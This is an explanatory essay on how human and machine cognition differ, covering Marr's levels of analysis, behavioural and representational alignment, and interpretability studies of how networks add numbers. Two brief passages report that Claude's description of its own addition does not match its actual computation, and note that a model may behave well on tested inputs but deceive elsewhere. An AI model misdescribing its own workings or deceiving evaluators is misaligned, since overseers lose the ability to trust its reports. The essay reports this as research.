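# Human and machine cognition: how they differ, and whether AI should be modelled on people

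## Being like people and serving people

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems increasingly do work that only people used to do, such as reading medical scans, driving cars, translating letters and writing programs. They often do it in ways that no person does. Engineers, psychologists and philosophers disagree about whether designers should make machines sense, reason and decide roughly as people do, or let them work differently as long as the results are good.

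In breast cancer screening, radiologists search mammograms, which are X-ray images of the breast, for signs of a tumour. Neural networks, programs that learn from examples, can also do this, and they have matched human specialists on several kinds of medical image. In 2022 *Differences between human and machine perception in medical diagnosis* compared the information each relies on by altering the images and testing how well their judgements held up. For soft tissue lesions, the networks relied on very fine detail that radiologists ignore, and this detail lay outside the areas radiologists found most suspicious. For microcalcifications, which are tiny deposits of calcium, the comparison was inconclusive.

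The network's odd route to a diagnosis may be a fault, a merit or neither. It is a fault if the network relies on something other than the disease, such as the traces that one make of scanner leaves in an image, because the network will then fail when the hospital buys a different scanner. It is a merit if the fine detail carries a real sign of cancer that the human eye misses. It may be neither, because a hospital wants tumours caught early with few false alarms, and a network that achieves this for the hospital's patients meets that need, whichever features it relies on. Comparing the network with radiologists shows that it works differently from them, but not which of these readings is right. Finding out whether it serves patients takes other evidence, starting with its performance on images from hospitals that played no part in its training.

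### Networks, training and representations

A neural network passes data through layers of simple connected units, which engineers call neurons because brain cells loosely inspired them. Each connection has a strength, called its weight. During training, the network processes a very large number of examples, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to improve the output when it is wrong. Programmers don't specify which features the network should detect. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains that in a network for images, the first layers might come to detect edges and simple shapes, which deeper layers combine into faces or objects.

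At every layer, the network's representation of the input is a pattern of numbers. Two patterns can be close together or far apart. To take an example from Reis and La Cava's *Towards Integrated Alignment* (2025), one would expect the patterns for "bicycle" and "unicycle" to be closer than those for "bicycle" and "giraffe".

A language model is a neural network that learns from enormous amounts of text to predict the next word or piece of a word. This first stage produces a base model. Developers then put the base model through post-training, in which they reward outputs that people prefer or answers that a checker can confirm, to turn it into an assistant such as ChatGPT or Anthropic's Claude. In both stages, developers choose the goal and the data but don't specify the steps the model should use to reach an answer. The model learns its own strategies during training. Anthropic's *Tracing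 the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) calls these strategies inscrutable to the developers, who have to find out afterwards what they are.

### Marr's three levels

"Route" is a loose word, because a machine can differ from a person in more than one way. The neuroscientist David Marr provided the standard way to be more precise. In his book *Vision* (1982), he argued that fully understanding any information-processing device requires three levels of description, which he explained using a supermarket till.

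The top level, the problem, covers what the till does and why that is the right thing to do. The till adds rather than multiplies because of what people expect of a bill. A customer who buys nothing should owe nothing. The total should not depend on the order in which goods reach the cashier, or on whether the customer sorts them into two piles and pays for each separately. Buying something and returning it should cost nothing overall. It is a mathematical theorem that these conditions, none of which involves digits or wires, define addition.

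One level down is the procedure, which consists of a representation of numbers and an algorithm. The till could represent thirty-seven as 37 in decimal, 100101 in binary or XXXVII in Roman numerals. Each notation makes some facts easy to see and others hard. It is easy to see from the decimal form whether a number is a power of ten but hard to see whether it is a power of two, and the reverse is true in binary. The algorithm is the series of steps for getting from the prices to the total. The usual one starts with the rightmost digits and carries when a column comes to more than nine.

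The bottom level is the physical machinery, such as transistors or gears, that carries out the steps. A child who adds two prices on paper, working right to left and carrying the one, may be following the same algorithm as the till, even though the child's brain and the till have completely different machinery.

Marr stressed that the three levels constrain one another only loosely, so similarity at one level is weak evidence of similarity at another. The child and the till can solve the same problem by the same procedure with different machinery. Two electronic tills, one working in decimal and the other in binary, have the same machinery and print the same bill by different procedures. Marr used this point against a popular objection of the time that a computer could never do what a brain does because a brain works in parallel and a computer works one step at a time. He replied that any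 parallel procedure can be rewritten as a serial one.

Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025) argue in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* that the scheme also applies to language models. At the top level, the problem that shaped the base model was predicting text, but people ask language models to count, translate or give advice. This mismatch can show in the models' mistakes. When GPT-4, which OpenAI has long since replaced, was asked to count the letters in a list, it was right 97% of the time when the answer was 30 but 17% of the time when the answer was 29, probably because "30" is more common in writing than "29". Someone counting letters one by one would find the two lists about equally hard. A test that used only lists of 30 letters would have overstated GPT-4's ability to count.

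### Four kinds of likeness

With the levels in hand, "like a person" splits into at least four claims.

The weakest kind of likeness is that a machine gives the same answers as people. This differs from being good at the task, since people are sometimes wrong and a machine that is always right will then disagree with them. *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026), a study of vision models, scored answers about silhouettes against both the most common human answer and the correct answer, and the two scores diverged.

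A stronger claim is that the machine makes the same errors as people, getting the same items wrong more often than would be expected by chance, given how accurate each is. *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (2026) builds this condition into its measure. Behavioural alignment is agreement in both answers and errors.

The third kind of likeness is in representation. People find a bicycle more like a unicycle than like a giraffe, and a network may or may not represent the three in the same way. *Getting aligned on representational alignment* (Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) defines representational alignment as the extent to which the internal representations of two systems agree. The fourth kind is likeness of mechanism, where the machine gets from input to output by the steps a person would take. Likeness of physical machinery could be a fifth, and some engineers do build chips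 modelled on nerve tissue, but the arguments about design mostly concern the other four.

Muttenthaler and colleagues point out that if two systems behave differently, something inside them must differ, but similar behaviour doesn't show whether they work the same way. They give the example of bubblesort and quicksort, which produce the same sorted list by different methods. Bubblesort goes through the list repeatedly, swapping neighbours that are in the wrong order, until there are none left to swap. Quicksort picks one item, divides the rest into smaller and larger items, and sorts each group in the same way. Asking a model how it reached an answer doesn't solve the problem, because its account may not match what it did. Anthropic found that Claude adds 36 and 59 along two parallel paths but, when asked, describes carrying the one.

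A system's errors are better evidence of which algorithm it uses than its correct answers are. Marr noted that different algorithms tend to fail in very different ways when pushed to their limits, and he and his colleague Tomaso Poggio dropped their first account of how the brain combines the images from two eyes because of such evidence. But similar errors don't prove that two systems use the same algorithm, since different algorithms could share a weakness.

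### Likeness and purpose

All four likenesses compare a machine with people. Alignment to human purposes is a different relation, in which the system serves people's ends whether or not it resembles them. For robots, *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* (2026) frames the question as whether someone with a stake in an action thinks the robot should do it, rather than whether the robot could. Whose ends count and what to do when they conflict are hard questions, but they are separate from whether the system resembles people.

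Familiar cases show likeness and purpose coming apart in both directions.

| Case | Is it like people? | Does it serve their purposes? |
|---|---|---|
| Pocket calculator | Hardly: it does not tire or make slips | Yes |
| Swindler | Yes, in all four ways | No |
| Driver who copies other drivers' speeding | Yes, in behaviour | No: they want to arrive unharmed |
| Network that reads mammograms by fine detail | Not in what it relies on | Depends on its results |

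Marr observed that pocket calculators usually work directly in decimal, so in its notation, and perhaps in its steps, a calculator may be closer to a schoolchild than to a general-purpose computer. It differs from people mostly in not making their mistakes, which is why they buy it. A calculator that reproduced those mistakes would interest a psychologist but be useless to a shopkeeper.

The swindler is just like his victim, and this is part of the problem. Their shared concepts help him see the situation as the victim does, understand what the victim hopes for and fears, and use that knowledge to take the money. The speeding driver's failure is more ordinary. How people drive is a poor guide to what they want from a journey, so a driver, human or automatic, who treats it as the standard will copy people's lapses as well as their skill.

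Experiments on language models show the same split. Post-training is meant to make the models useful, but Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026), in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, found that it also makes them worse at predicting what people do. They gathered transcripts of psychology experiments with 208,021 participants and measured how much probability each model gave to the participants' responses. In one experiment, people judged whether strings such as "bunkpunk" were English words, and one participant rejected "seaplane". A good model of human behaviour has to give that mistake some probability, even though an assistant should accept the word. In three families of models, the base model predicted people better than its post-trained version in almost every direct comparison.

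The effects were small, with averages between 0.07 and 0.14 in Cohen's *d*, a measure on which 0.2 is conventionally called small. Extra training does not by itself cause them. Centaur, a model further trained on data from human experiments, predicted people's behaviour better than it had before that training, even on tasks it had not seen. The effect depends on the aim of the training. Binz and colleagues measured how closely models resembled people, not how useful they were, so they did not show that being less human makes an assistant more useful. They did show that work towards one goal can set back the other.

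A machine may still need to be like people in some ways to serve them. *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) argues that what people value depends on the concepts they use to understand a situation, so a machine that lacks those concepts will get the values wrong. The paper develops this argument for inverse reinforcement learning, a method that infers what someone wants from what they do. Suppose a household robot has no concept of fragility and watches its owner carry a vase slowly across the room. It may conclude that the owner likes to walk slowly. The argument is persuasive for machines that must infer what people want, or apply it to situations nobody foresaw. It doesn't apply to the calculator, whose purpose the designers settled in advance. Even where a machine needs shared concepts, they are not enough, since the swindler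 shares his victims' concepts and uses them to cheat.

People may also want to follow what a machine is doing. In *When Planes Fly Better than Birds*, Banerjee (2025) warns that the familiar comparison between AI and aviation may mislead. Aeroplanes do not flap, and they often fly better than birds. In Marr's terms, a plane and a bird solve the same problem of staying aloft by different means. But well-understood physical laws govern flight, whereas intelligence is tied to goals, values and contexts, and people want AI systems to be safe, comprehensible and fair as well as effective. A machine that reasons in a human way may be easier to check and to trust in a hospital or a court. This argument treats likeness to people as a means, so its strength depends on the evidence that likeness makes a given system easier to check.

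*Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* counts it as a kind of misalignment when a robot does the right thing for the wrong internal reasons. This is a reasonable concern, because the right behaviour can stop when circumstances change. But a reason is not wrong just because people do not use it. The mammogram network goes wrong if the fine detail it uses has no lasting connection with cancer. Radiologists do not use that detail, which is a reason to investigate it but does not show that the network is wrong to use it.

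### Two meanings of "behavioural alignment"

Psychologists and vision researchers usually use "behavioural alignment" to mean matching human behaviour, but safety researchers often use it to mean judging whether a system is aligned to human purposes from its inputs and outputs alone. Reis and La Cava use the term in the safety sense, and by "representational" approaches they mean checking a model's internals against what people expect and prefer. They note that outputs can be tested even when a company keeps its model's internals secret, but that a model may behave well on the tested inputs and badly on others, and that deception is hard to catch this way.

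The word "aligned" is just as easy to misread by itself. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (2026) uses it for any model that has been through post-training, and cites evidence that such models predict people's opinions far worse than base models do. Binz and colleagues use "alignment" to mean closeness to human behaviour, and distinguish this from the safety sense in a footnote. In their sense, the models that the 2026 paper calls "aligned" would be less aligned than base models.

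From here on, "behavioural alignment" means agreement with human behaviour, including its errors, and the safety sense is written out as "judging a system by its outputs". The two standards can favour different answers to the same question. In *Pressure Reveals Character*, Petrova and Burden (2026) judged 24 models by their behaviour in 904 scenarios testing honesty, safety and related qualities. In one kind of scenario, a user with a flawed business plan mentions having been through a startup accelerator. The model passes if it stands by its criticism, though a person in the model's position might well back down.

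## Why machine cognition might differ from human cognition

One reason to expect machines to think differently from people is that they don't face the same limits. The psychologist Tom Griffiths (2020), in *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations*, argued that people are limited in time, computing power and communication. A person has to learn everything from well under a million hours of experience, has a single brain of fixed capacity, and can't copy the contents of that brain into another. Engineers can often give a machine more data, more processors and an exact copy of what another machine has learned.

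Spelled out, the argument runs as follows:

1. Limits on lifetime, computation and communication have shaped how people think.
2. Machines work under other limits.
3. The best procedure for a task depends on the limits of whoever carries it out.
4. So machines that do human tasks well will probably do them by other procedures.

The conclusion is about mechanism and not about answers.

### Multiplying 47 by 36

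Most adults know the products up to ten times ten by heart and can keep only a few items in mind at once. To multiply 47 by 36, they might work out 47 times 30, which is 1,410, and 47 times 6, which is 282, then add the two to get 1,692. Each step is simple, but the hard part is remembering 1,410 while working out 282.

A machine can store the product of every pair of whole numbers from 0 to 99 in about 20 kilobytes, using two bytes for each of the 10,000 products. To multiply 47 by 36, it goes to row 47, column 36, and reads off 1,692. It doesn't split the numbers or carry digits as a person might, so the calculation takes no more work than 50 times 20, which people find much easier. The two methods also produce different errors. A child who has misunderstood carrying will get many products wrong, whereas one corrupted entry in the table affects only one product.

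Griffiths uses a formula from AI research, known as rational metareasoning, that makes the third premise exact. A reasoner should choose the computation *c* that maximises

value of the best action, as estimated by *c* − cost of *c*.

The right answer is equally useful whether a person or a machine produces it, but the resources needed to produce it differ. A person would need a very long time to memorize 10,000 products but only seconds to split the problem into parts. Storing the products would use almost none of the machine's resources.

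The example also shows a limit to the argument. Once a task is too large for the machine's memory, the machine's best procedure starts to look like the child's. A table for eight-digit numbers would need 10 quadrillion entries, so a better method is to cut each number into two-digit blocks, look up the products of the blocks, shift them into place and add, which is school long multiplication with bigger digits.

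Griffiths's own examples, the Rubik's cube and Go, follow the same pattern. Computer analysis has shown that no position of a Rubik's cube is more than 20 moves from the solution, but the shortest solutions have little structure and are stored in a gigantic lookup table. The fastest human solvers need about 50 moves, but their method fits in a booklet. They memorise a few dozen to a few hundred sequences and work through intermediate goals, such as completing one side. Go experts have called some moves by AI systems alien because they could not see what goal the moves served. On Griffiths's account, there may have been no such goal, because intermediate goals save computation, and a system with enough of it can choose a move for a small expected advantage many turns later.

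### Turing and the bitter lesson

People have suspected that machines might think in their own way since AI research began. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, the mathematician Alan Turing (1950) proposed replacing the question of whether machines can think with a game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a hidden person and a hidden machine, and tries to tell them apart. Turing saw that this might be unfair to the machine, which might do something that deserves to be called thinking but is "very different from what a man does". He called this objection very strong, and replied only that it need not trouble anyone if a machine can play the game well. Failing the game therefore doesn't show that a machine can't think, though success counts in its favour.

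In one of Turing's sample exchanges for the imitation game, the player is asked to add 34,957 and 70,764. After about thirty seconds, the player answers 105,621, which is 100 too low. A machine that immediately gave the correct answer, 105,721, would be easier to distinguish from a person.

Turing also explained that a digital computer with enough storage and speed can be programmed to imitate any other. A computer can therefore follow the human steps for multiplication if someone writes them down. The argument from limits is about which steps are worth taking, so it doesn't rule out a machine taking the human ones.

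Almost seventy years later, Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards, drew a similar conclusion from the history of AI in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). In 1997 a chess program beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by searching enormous numbers of positions. Researchers who had tried to build in human understanding of chess were dismayed, and protested that people did not play that way. The same thing happened in Go twenty years later. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat programs that drew on knowledge of words, speech sounds and the vocal tract. Sutton argued that each time, built-in human knowledge helped at first but then held progress back, while methods that could use more computation eventually did better as computation became cheaper.

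Griffiths's account helps explain why machine and human cognition might differ. A learner needs either plenty of data or good inductive biases, meaning anything besides the data that steers it towards one conclusion over another. Engineers can often give a machine more data, which may be easier than designing good biases. People can't increase their own data in the same way, so they depend on their biases.

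Sutton criticised building in "how we think we think", and researchers' theories of thought may be wrong. Researchers never showed, for example, that a listener's brain uses their hand-written rules for recognising vowels. The failure of such rules is therefore good evidence against relying on introspection, but weaker evidence against copying the mechanisms people really have. Sutton also wanted machines to resemble people in their ability to discover, since he hoped for agents "that can discover like we can". The winning methods still had some structure built in. Sutton noted that modern vision networks use convolution, which applies the same small detector all over an image.

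Sutton disagrees with the many people who saw language models' large gains from scale as another example of the bitter lesson. According to *年近70，强化学习之父Sutton创业成立Oak Lab，向LLM范式宣战* (钟, 2026), he regards the models as good imitators of people that depend on a fixed stock of data and stop learning once released. In July 2026 he and Khurram Javed founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that learn from their own experience. In a speech that month, according to *图灵奖得主理查德·萨顿：AI要像婴儿般自主进化* (胡, 2026), he urged researchers to look for the principles of intelligence and leave agents to discover the contents of human minds.

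According to *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab* (Constantin, 2026), Oak Lab aims to build a system that learns in real time on about 20 watts. That is roughly the power a human brain uses. If Oak Lab succeeds, its system will work under limits much closer to human ones than today's language models do, and the argument from limits will give less reason to expect its thinking to be alien.

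### How much the limits explain

Griffiths's three limits can't fully explain human thought because, as he says, all vertebrates share them. A limit rules out procedures that exceed it but doesn't determine which of the remaining ones people use. It is also hard to say how much data a person learns from. Griffiths suggests thinking of evolution as a kind of earlier training that leaves newborns with useful biases.

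Other constraints matter too. In *The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis*, Bosch, Sommers and colleagues (2026) use the biological term *Umwelt* for the part of the world that a creature can sense, understand and act on. Bees see ultraviolet, which reveals flower patterns invisible to people, but they do not see red. Mantis shrimps have sixteen types of light receptor, compared with three in people. Such differences persist even between species that evolved in overlapping environments. Bosch and colleagues attribute them to senses, bodies, goals and energy supply, as well as surroundings. Griffiths's list therefore looks too short, but this evidence supports the wider argument, because machines differ from people in most of these ways too.

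### Machines that learn from people

Machines plainly work under different limits from people in their hardware and data. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, learned from over 400 billion words and pieces of words. Griffiths estimates that a person would have to talk without a break for over 5,000 years to say that much.

Language models learn from text that people wrote for readers who can hold only a few things in mind, so it is full of worked examples, intermediate goals and arguments cut into short steps. A model trained to predict the next line of an arithmetic textbook does better if it produces the partial products 1,410 and 282 before giving the answer, 1,692. Training can therefore teach a machine to work in steps that suit human limits, even though the machine doesn't have those limits.

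Bosch and colleagues make a similar point about vision, arguing that the networks researchers usually compare with brains all inhabit a human-centred *Umwelt*, or perceptual world. The networks learn from photographs that people took of places people go, often sorted into categories that people named. Common designs also borrow features of the visual system, such as its hierarchy of stages. Any likeness between these networks and people may therefore be weak evidence about machines in general.

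This is a serious objection to expecting language models to be wholly alien. But it applies more to what they produce than to how they produce it, because different procedures can predict the same text. Someone who had memorized all 10,000 products could still write out the school method for a pupil. Claude seems to do something similar when it adds along two parallel paths but describes carrying the one.

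Tremblay, Marois and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Minds*, argue that human and artificial cognition work by comparable mechanisms. They review 363 articles, comparing the two function by function, and find that both rely on statistical processing, association and approximation, and that both are prone to bias, distorted memory and decisions that are hard to explain. They acknowledge differences in embodiment, intention and conscious experience. They say many sceptics compare machines with an idealised person who reasons by strict logic, although psychologists have found that people mostly don't reason that way.

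Tremblay and colleagues are right about the idealised person. Guessing from patterns does not in itself make a language model unlike people. Their claim about mechanisms is harder to accept, because "statistical processing" is broad enough to cover very different mechanisms. Bubblesort and quicksort, for example, both work by comparing items but are different algorithms. Shared biases could come from shared mechanisms, but a model could also have learned them from biased human writing. Tremblay and colleagues also say openly that they set out to support the case that the two are "very much alike", and a narrative review gives its authors much freedom in choosing what to include. Their evidence supports a modest conclusion, that people and machines have similar strengths and weaknesses on many tasks, which is compatible with the argument from limits.

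### Whether one world forces one representation

Another challenge to the link between limits and procedures is that some methods work well under almost any limits. For example, a person and a computer can both search a dictionary well by opening it near the middle and discarding the half that can't contain the word. If the world's structure allows only a few good ways to represent it, capable systems may end up with similar representations whatever they are made of.

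In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) propose that neural networks trained on images or text are converging on the same statistical model of the reality behind them. The name refers to Plato's allegory of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of real things. Here, the images and text are the shadows. Huh and colleagues expect convergence because fewer representations work for many tasks than for one, larger networks are more likely to find the best representation, and training favours simple solutions.

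They also have a mathematical argument, for an idealised world. Take two things, *a* and *b*, and compare how often they occur together with how often they would do so by chance:

PMI(*a*, *b*) = log [ P(*a* and *b*) / (P(*a*) × P(*b*)) ]

Pointwise mutual information (PMI) is the logarithm of how many times more often two things occur together than chance predicts. Suppose cups appear in 10% of scenes, saucers in 4% and both together in 2%. By chance, they would appear together in only 0.4% of scenes, so they co-occur five times as often as chance predicts, and their PMI is log 5. Huh and colleagues show that certain networks, trained to tell things that occur together from things that don't, learn representations in which the similarity of two things equals their PMI plus a constant. If every event produces exactly one image and one description, and no two events share either, then co-occurrence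 rates are the same in images and text, and a network trained on images will learn the same similarities as one trained on text.

Real images and sentences do not match up like this. A description of a solar eclipse leaves out most of what a spectator sees, and no photograph shows that someone believes in free speech. The hypothesis therefore has to be tested by measurement. The main test used 1,024 captioned images from Wikipedia. For each image, the researchers found the ten others that a vision model represented as most similar. They did the same for the captions with a language model, then counted how many items the two lists shared. Better language models matched vision models more closely, but the score reached only 0.16 out of 1. Huh and colleagues left open whether that score indicates strong similarity.

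Later tests have made the evidence for convergence look weaker. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) found that larger networks can score higher on similarity for reasons unrelated to what they have learned. Wide networks tend to look alike by chance on some measures, and deep ones have more layers to search for a good match. To correct for this, the researchers shuffled the pairs to measure how much similarity arose by chance, and counted only the similarity above that level. The correlation between similarity and the language model's ability then fell from 0.86 to 0.45 on one measure of the overall layout of the representations, but stayed near 0.85 on nearest neighbours. They concluded that models are converging on which things are close to which, but found little evidence that the whole layout is converging.

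Even the agreement on nearest neighbours may be coarse. Ten items are about 1% of a collection of 1,024, and two models may pick the same neighbour from so small a collection because it contains nothing closer. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) enlarged the collection to 15 million. For one vision model and one language model, the overlap among the ten nearest neighbours fell from 0.135 to 0.008, which is still far above chance. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models, compared in the same way, kept scores between 0.35 and 0.62. Given a photograph of a car, a vision model may find cars in the same pose while a language model finds captions that name the same make. Agreement held steady when Koepke and colleagues widened the neighbourhood to 1% of the larger collection, so the models share broad categories but arrange the details differently.

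Whether overall layouts converge is still disputed, because *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) showed that correcting for the search across many layers can itself remove the trend.

Models could converge with one another without converging with people, though there is some evidence of convergence with people. Huh and colleagues confirmed an earlier finding that language models trained only on text represent the similarities between colours much as people perceive them. Bosch and colleagues note, however, that standard vision networks rely on texture where people rely on shape, and that better performance doesn't reliably make a network's representations more like the brain's. Huh and colleagues concede that AI researchers often try to imitate people, which could produce human-like representations even if other kinds of intelligence are possible. They also think systems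 built for a single purpose might not converge at all, because shortcuts may work better for them.

People and machines could also share representations but process them differently. Both might represent 47 as slightly less than 48, for example, and still multiply it in different ways. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports a similar split among language models, whose representations agree mainly in the early processing of the input and not in the computation that turns input into a decision. Part of that agreement comes from the networks' common design, since untrained networks scored 0.864 on a measure of similarity and trained ones 0.612. So the world may well lead people and machines to the same broad categories, while their different limits still lead them to use those categories differently.

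### From different to better left different

If machines do work differently from people, designers who want to leave them that way still have to show that the machine's procedure serves people's ends at least as well as a human-like one, including in cases nobody has tested. They also have to show that any gain outweighs what people lose by not being able to follow the procedure. This is easy for a multiplication table with 10,000 entries, because someone can check them all. It is much harder for a network that reads mammograms, because nobody can list every image it will be given.

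Griffiths's reasoning sometimes supports making machines think like people. A space probe with little power and a slow link to Earth has to learn and decide for itself under limits like a person's, so human solutions may suit it. Software that adapts to individual users may have to learn from a few examples, because people are accustomed to dealing with each other and will expect it to learn as quickly as a person does.

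Writers often use a comparison with aeroplanes in place of this missing step. Turing used a version of it when he said that nobody should penalise a man for losing a race against an aeroplane. Banerjee applies it to design, asking why machines should keep habits of thought that people have because of slow neurons, scarce energy and limited memory. Aeroplanes do show that engineers can surpass a natural ability without copying how nature does it, which is enough to refute the claim that a machine must think like a person to perform well.

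The success of aeroplanes doesn't show that designs unlike nature's are better in general. Many early flying machines were unlike birds and crashed. Aeroplanes are also better than birds only for certain purposes, such as carrying hundreds of people across oceans. They can't land on a twig or feed on seeds, as a sparrow can. Birds and aeroplanes are also less different than they may seem. Both stay up on wings that produce lift, because both have to fly in air.

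The comparison between aeroplanes and birds is weakest for machines that work among people. A self-driving car can't do its job safely unless pedestrians and other drivers can guess what it will do next, whereas an aeroplane can do its job without being predictable to birds.

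## How models add numbers and recognise images

The argument from limits makes it likely that machines use different procedures from people to do the same tasks, but finding out what a particular machine does requires looking inside it. Researchers have done this in detail for two simple tasks, adding small numbers and naming the object in a photograph. They also tested their explanations by altering part of the network or part of the image and checking whether the answer changed as predicted.

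### Adding by turning

Seven hours after nine o'clock, it is four o'clock. Many people work this out by adding 9 and 7 to get 16 and then subtracting 12. They could also add angles. Each hour on a clock face takes up 30 degrees, so 9 is 270 degrees and 7 is 210 degrees, which add up to 480 degrees. A full turn of 360 degrees brings the hand back to where it began, so 480 degrees is the same position as 120 degrees, which is 4, and there is no separate step of subtracting 12.

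Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, found this method in a small network trained on arithmetic for a clock with 113 hours. The network was a transformer, the design behind most language models, with only one layer. It trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. Each number was entered as a separate symbol, with nothing to show its size or order. At first the network only memorised the pairs it trained on and failed on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the data it began to get the other pairs right, and its accuracy on them rose to nearly 100%.

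By then, the network represented each number as a position on a circle, given by the cosine and sine of an angle. To combine two angles, A and B, it used an identity from school trigonometry, along with the matching one for sines:

cos(A + B) = cos A × cos B − sin A × sin B

It then gave each of the 113 possible answers a score, which was highest when the answer's angle matched the total.

With 113 numbers on one circle, neighbouring numbers are only about 3 degrees apart, so the right answer would barely outscore the next one. The network therefore uses five circles at once. Moving up by one number turns the hand by a different amount on each circle, from about 45 degrees to 166 degrees. A wrong answer may land close to the right one on some circles but not on all five. If the circles counted equally, the right answer would score 5 and an answer one too high would score about −2.

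To check this account, Nanda and colleagues split the network's final scores into waves of different frequencies, one for each circle it could have used. Deleting any one of the five frequencies made the error much larger, while deleting all the others cut it by 70%. A memorised table would have been spread over all the frequencies, so deleting all but five should have ruined the network's performance.

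Small networks can also multiply on such a clock. According to *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026), they do it by turning multiplication into addition. On a clock with seven hours, numbered 0 to 6, every number except 0 is a power of 3. For example, 3² is 9, which is 2 on this clock, and 3³ is 27, which is 6. Multiplying 2 by 6 therefore means adding the exponents 2 and 3 to get 5. The answer is 3⁵, or 243, which is 5 on the clock. Ordinary multiplication gives the same result, since 2 × 6 is 12, which is also 5. The network adds the exponents by rotation. Few people would multiply like this in their heads, but engineers relied on the same idea for centuries when they used slide rules and tables of logarithms.

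Networks can learn different procedures for the same task. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes earlier experiments in which a change in the training settings led small networks to learn a different mechanism for the same sums.

### Addition in language models

Nanda and colleagues cautioned that larger models use more circuits to do much harder tasks. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) looked for rotation in three language models with six to eight billion weights each. They gave each model all 10,000 sums of two whole numbers below 100. GPT-J got 80.5% right, Pythia-6.9B 77.2% and Llama 3.1 8B 98.0%.

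In all three models, the representations of the numbers lie roughly on a helix, the shape of a spiral staircase. Going up the staircase, the numbers get larger. Going round it, they repeat, and they do so on several circles at once, with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100. On the circle of ten, for instance, 6, 16 and 36 are all in the same place. Adding the angles on each circle gives a different piece of information about 36 + 59:

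| Circle | Angle for 36 | Angle for 59 | Total | What follows about the sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 180° | 180° | It is odd |
| 5 | 72° | 288° | 360°, or 0° | It is a multiple of 5 |
| 10 | 216° | 324° | 540°, or 180° | It ends in 5 |
| 100 | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° | It is 95, or 95 plus a multiple of 100 |

In principle, the circle of 100 is enough for most of these sums. But each step on it is only 3.6 degrees, so a little noise makes 95 hard to tell from 94 or 96. The smaller circles rule out 94 and 96.

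A network may never use a pattern that appears in its representations. Kantamneni and Tegmark tested whether GPT-J uses the helix by activation patching, which means copying part of a network's internal state from one run into another. For example, they might run GPT-J on 36 + 59 and save its pattern for 36, then run it on 20 + 59 and replace the pattern for 20 with a reconstruction of the saved one. If the reconstruction contains the information GPT-J uses to add, the score for 95 should rise. Copying the whole pattern, which has 4,096 numbers, raised the score of the original answer by 8.34 on average. A reconstruction from the nine terms that describe the helix raised it by 7.21, compared with 3.09 for one from nine terms of an ordinary polynomial.

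This is strong evidence that the models use the helix to add, but the evidence that they do so by rotation is weaker. Kantamneni and Tegmark showed that GPT-J takes the helices for the two numbers and produces the helix for their sum, but they could not isolate the step that does this. They suspect that the model uses trigonometric identities. The helix also explained less about some other tasks, such as multiplying by 1.5.

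The periods in the table reflect human notation. The circle of ten represents a number's last digit, and Kantamneni and Tegmark point out that decimal digits are a kind of helix, with periods of 10, 100 and so on. The way developers split numbers into pieces of text also affects whether circles appear. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) found that, in models trained only on addition, circles appeared when a long number was split into several pieces, because the model then had to work out each piece as a remainder. When each number was a single piece, several strategies worked, and which one appeared depended on the algorithm that adjusted the weights.

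### Estimating the size and fixing the last digit

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in October 2024, adds 36 and 59. The model uses two paths, neither of which carries a one. One path combines something near 36 with something near 60 to estimate a total of about 92. The other deals only with the last digits, using what is in effect a memorised fact that 6 plus 9 ends in 5. Together they give 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5.

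The researchers tested this in a companion paper, *Circuit Tracing*, published in Anthropic's online series, the Transformer Circuits Thread. When they suppressed the signal for a first number ending in 6, the estimate of the size stayed mostly intact, but the model answered 98, which ends in 8 as 9 + 9 would. When they suppressed the signals for size instead, the path for the last digit worked as before. The paths are therefore separate, but the wrong answers didn't fully fit the pattern. Suppressing the signal for the 9 produced 91, where 6 + 6 would have given 92.

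The model also uses its memorised rule for adding 6 and 9 in text where a human reader would hardly notice a sum. Journals founded around 1960 reach their thirty-sixth volume in about 1995, and the rule helps the model predict that year in a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the rule with the one for adding 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998.

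The two accounts of addition are compatible. The path for the last digit has the same role as the circle of ten, and the path for size is a coarser version of what the circle of 100 provides. *Circuit Tracing* also found parts that don't fit the circles, such as units that respond to answers beginning with 9. Its method is limited too, because it studies a simplified copy of the model. It gave Lindsey and colleagues a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

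### When a larger model does not use the clock

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found in *Arithmetic in the Wild* that Llama 3.1 8B uses ordinary addition to work out what month is six months after August. August is the eighth month, so the model first computes 6 + 8 = 14 with the same machinery it uses for other sums, and then converts 14 into February. It doesn't use the method that Nanda and colleagues found, although that method seems well suited to months. Language models represent the months in a circle, so the model could have answered by turning the circle by half.

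The best evidence again comes from patching. When the researchers copied the relevant part of the model's state from the question about August into an unrelated addition problem, the model tended to answer 14 and never answered with a month. The copied state also distinguished a total of 3 from a total of 15, although both correspond to March. Even when the model answered a month question incorrectly, it had often added correctly and then failed to convert the total to a month. When the researchers patched from questions it had missed, such as twenty months after October, the model gave the correct total (30 in this example) in 63% of cases.

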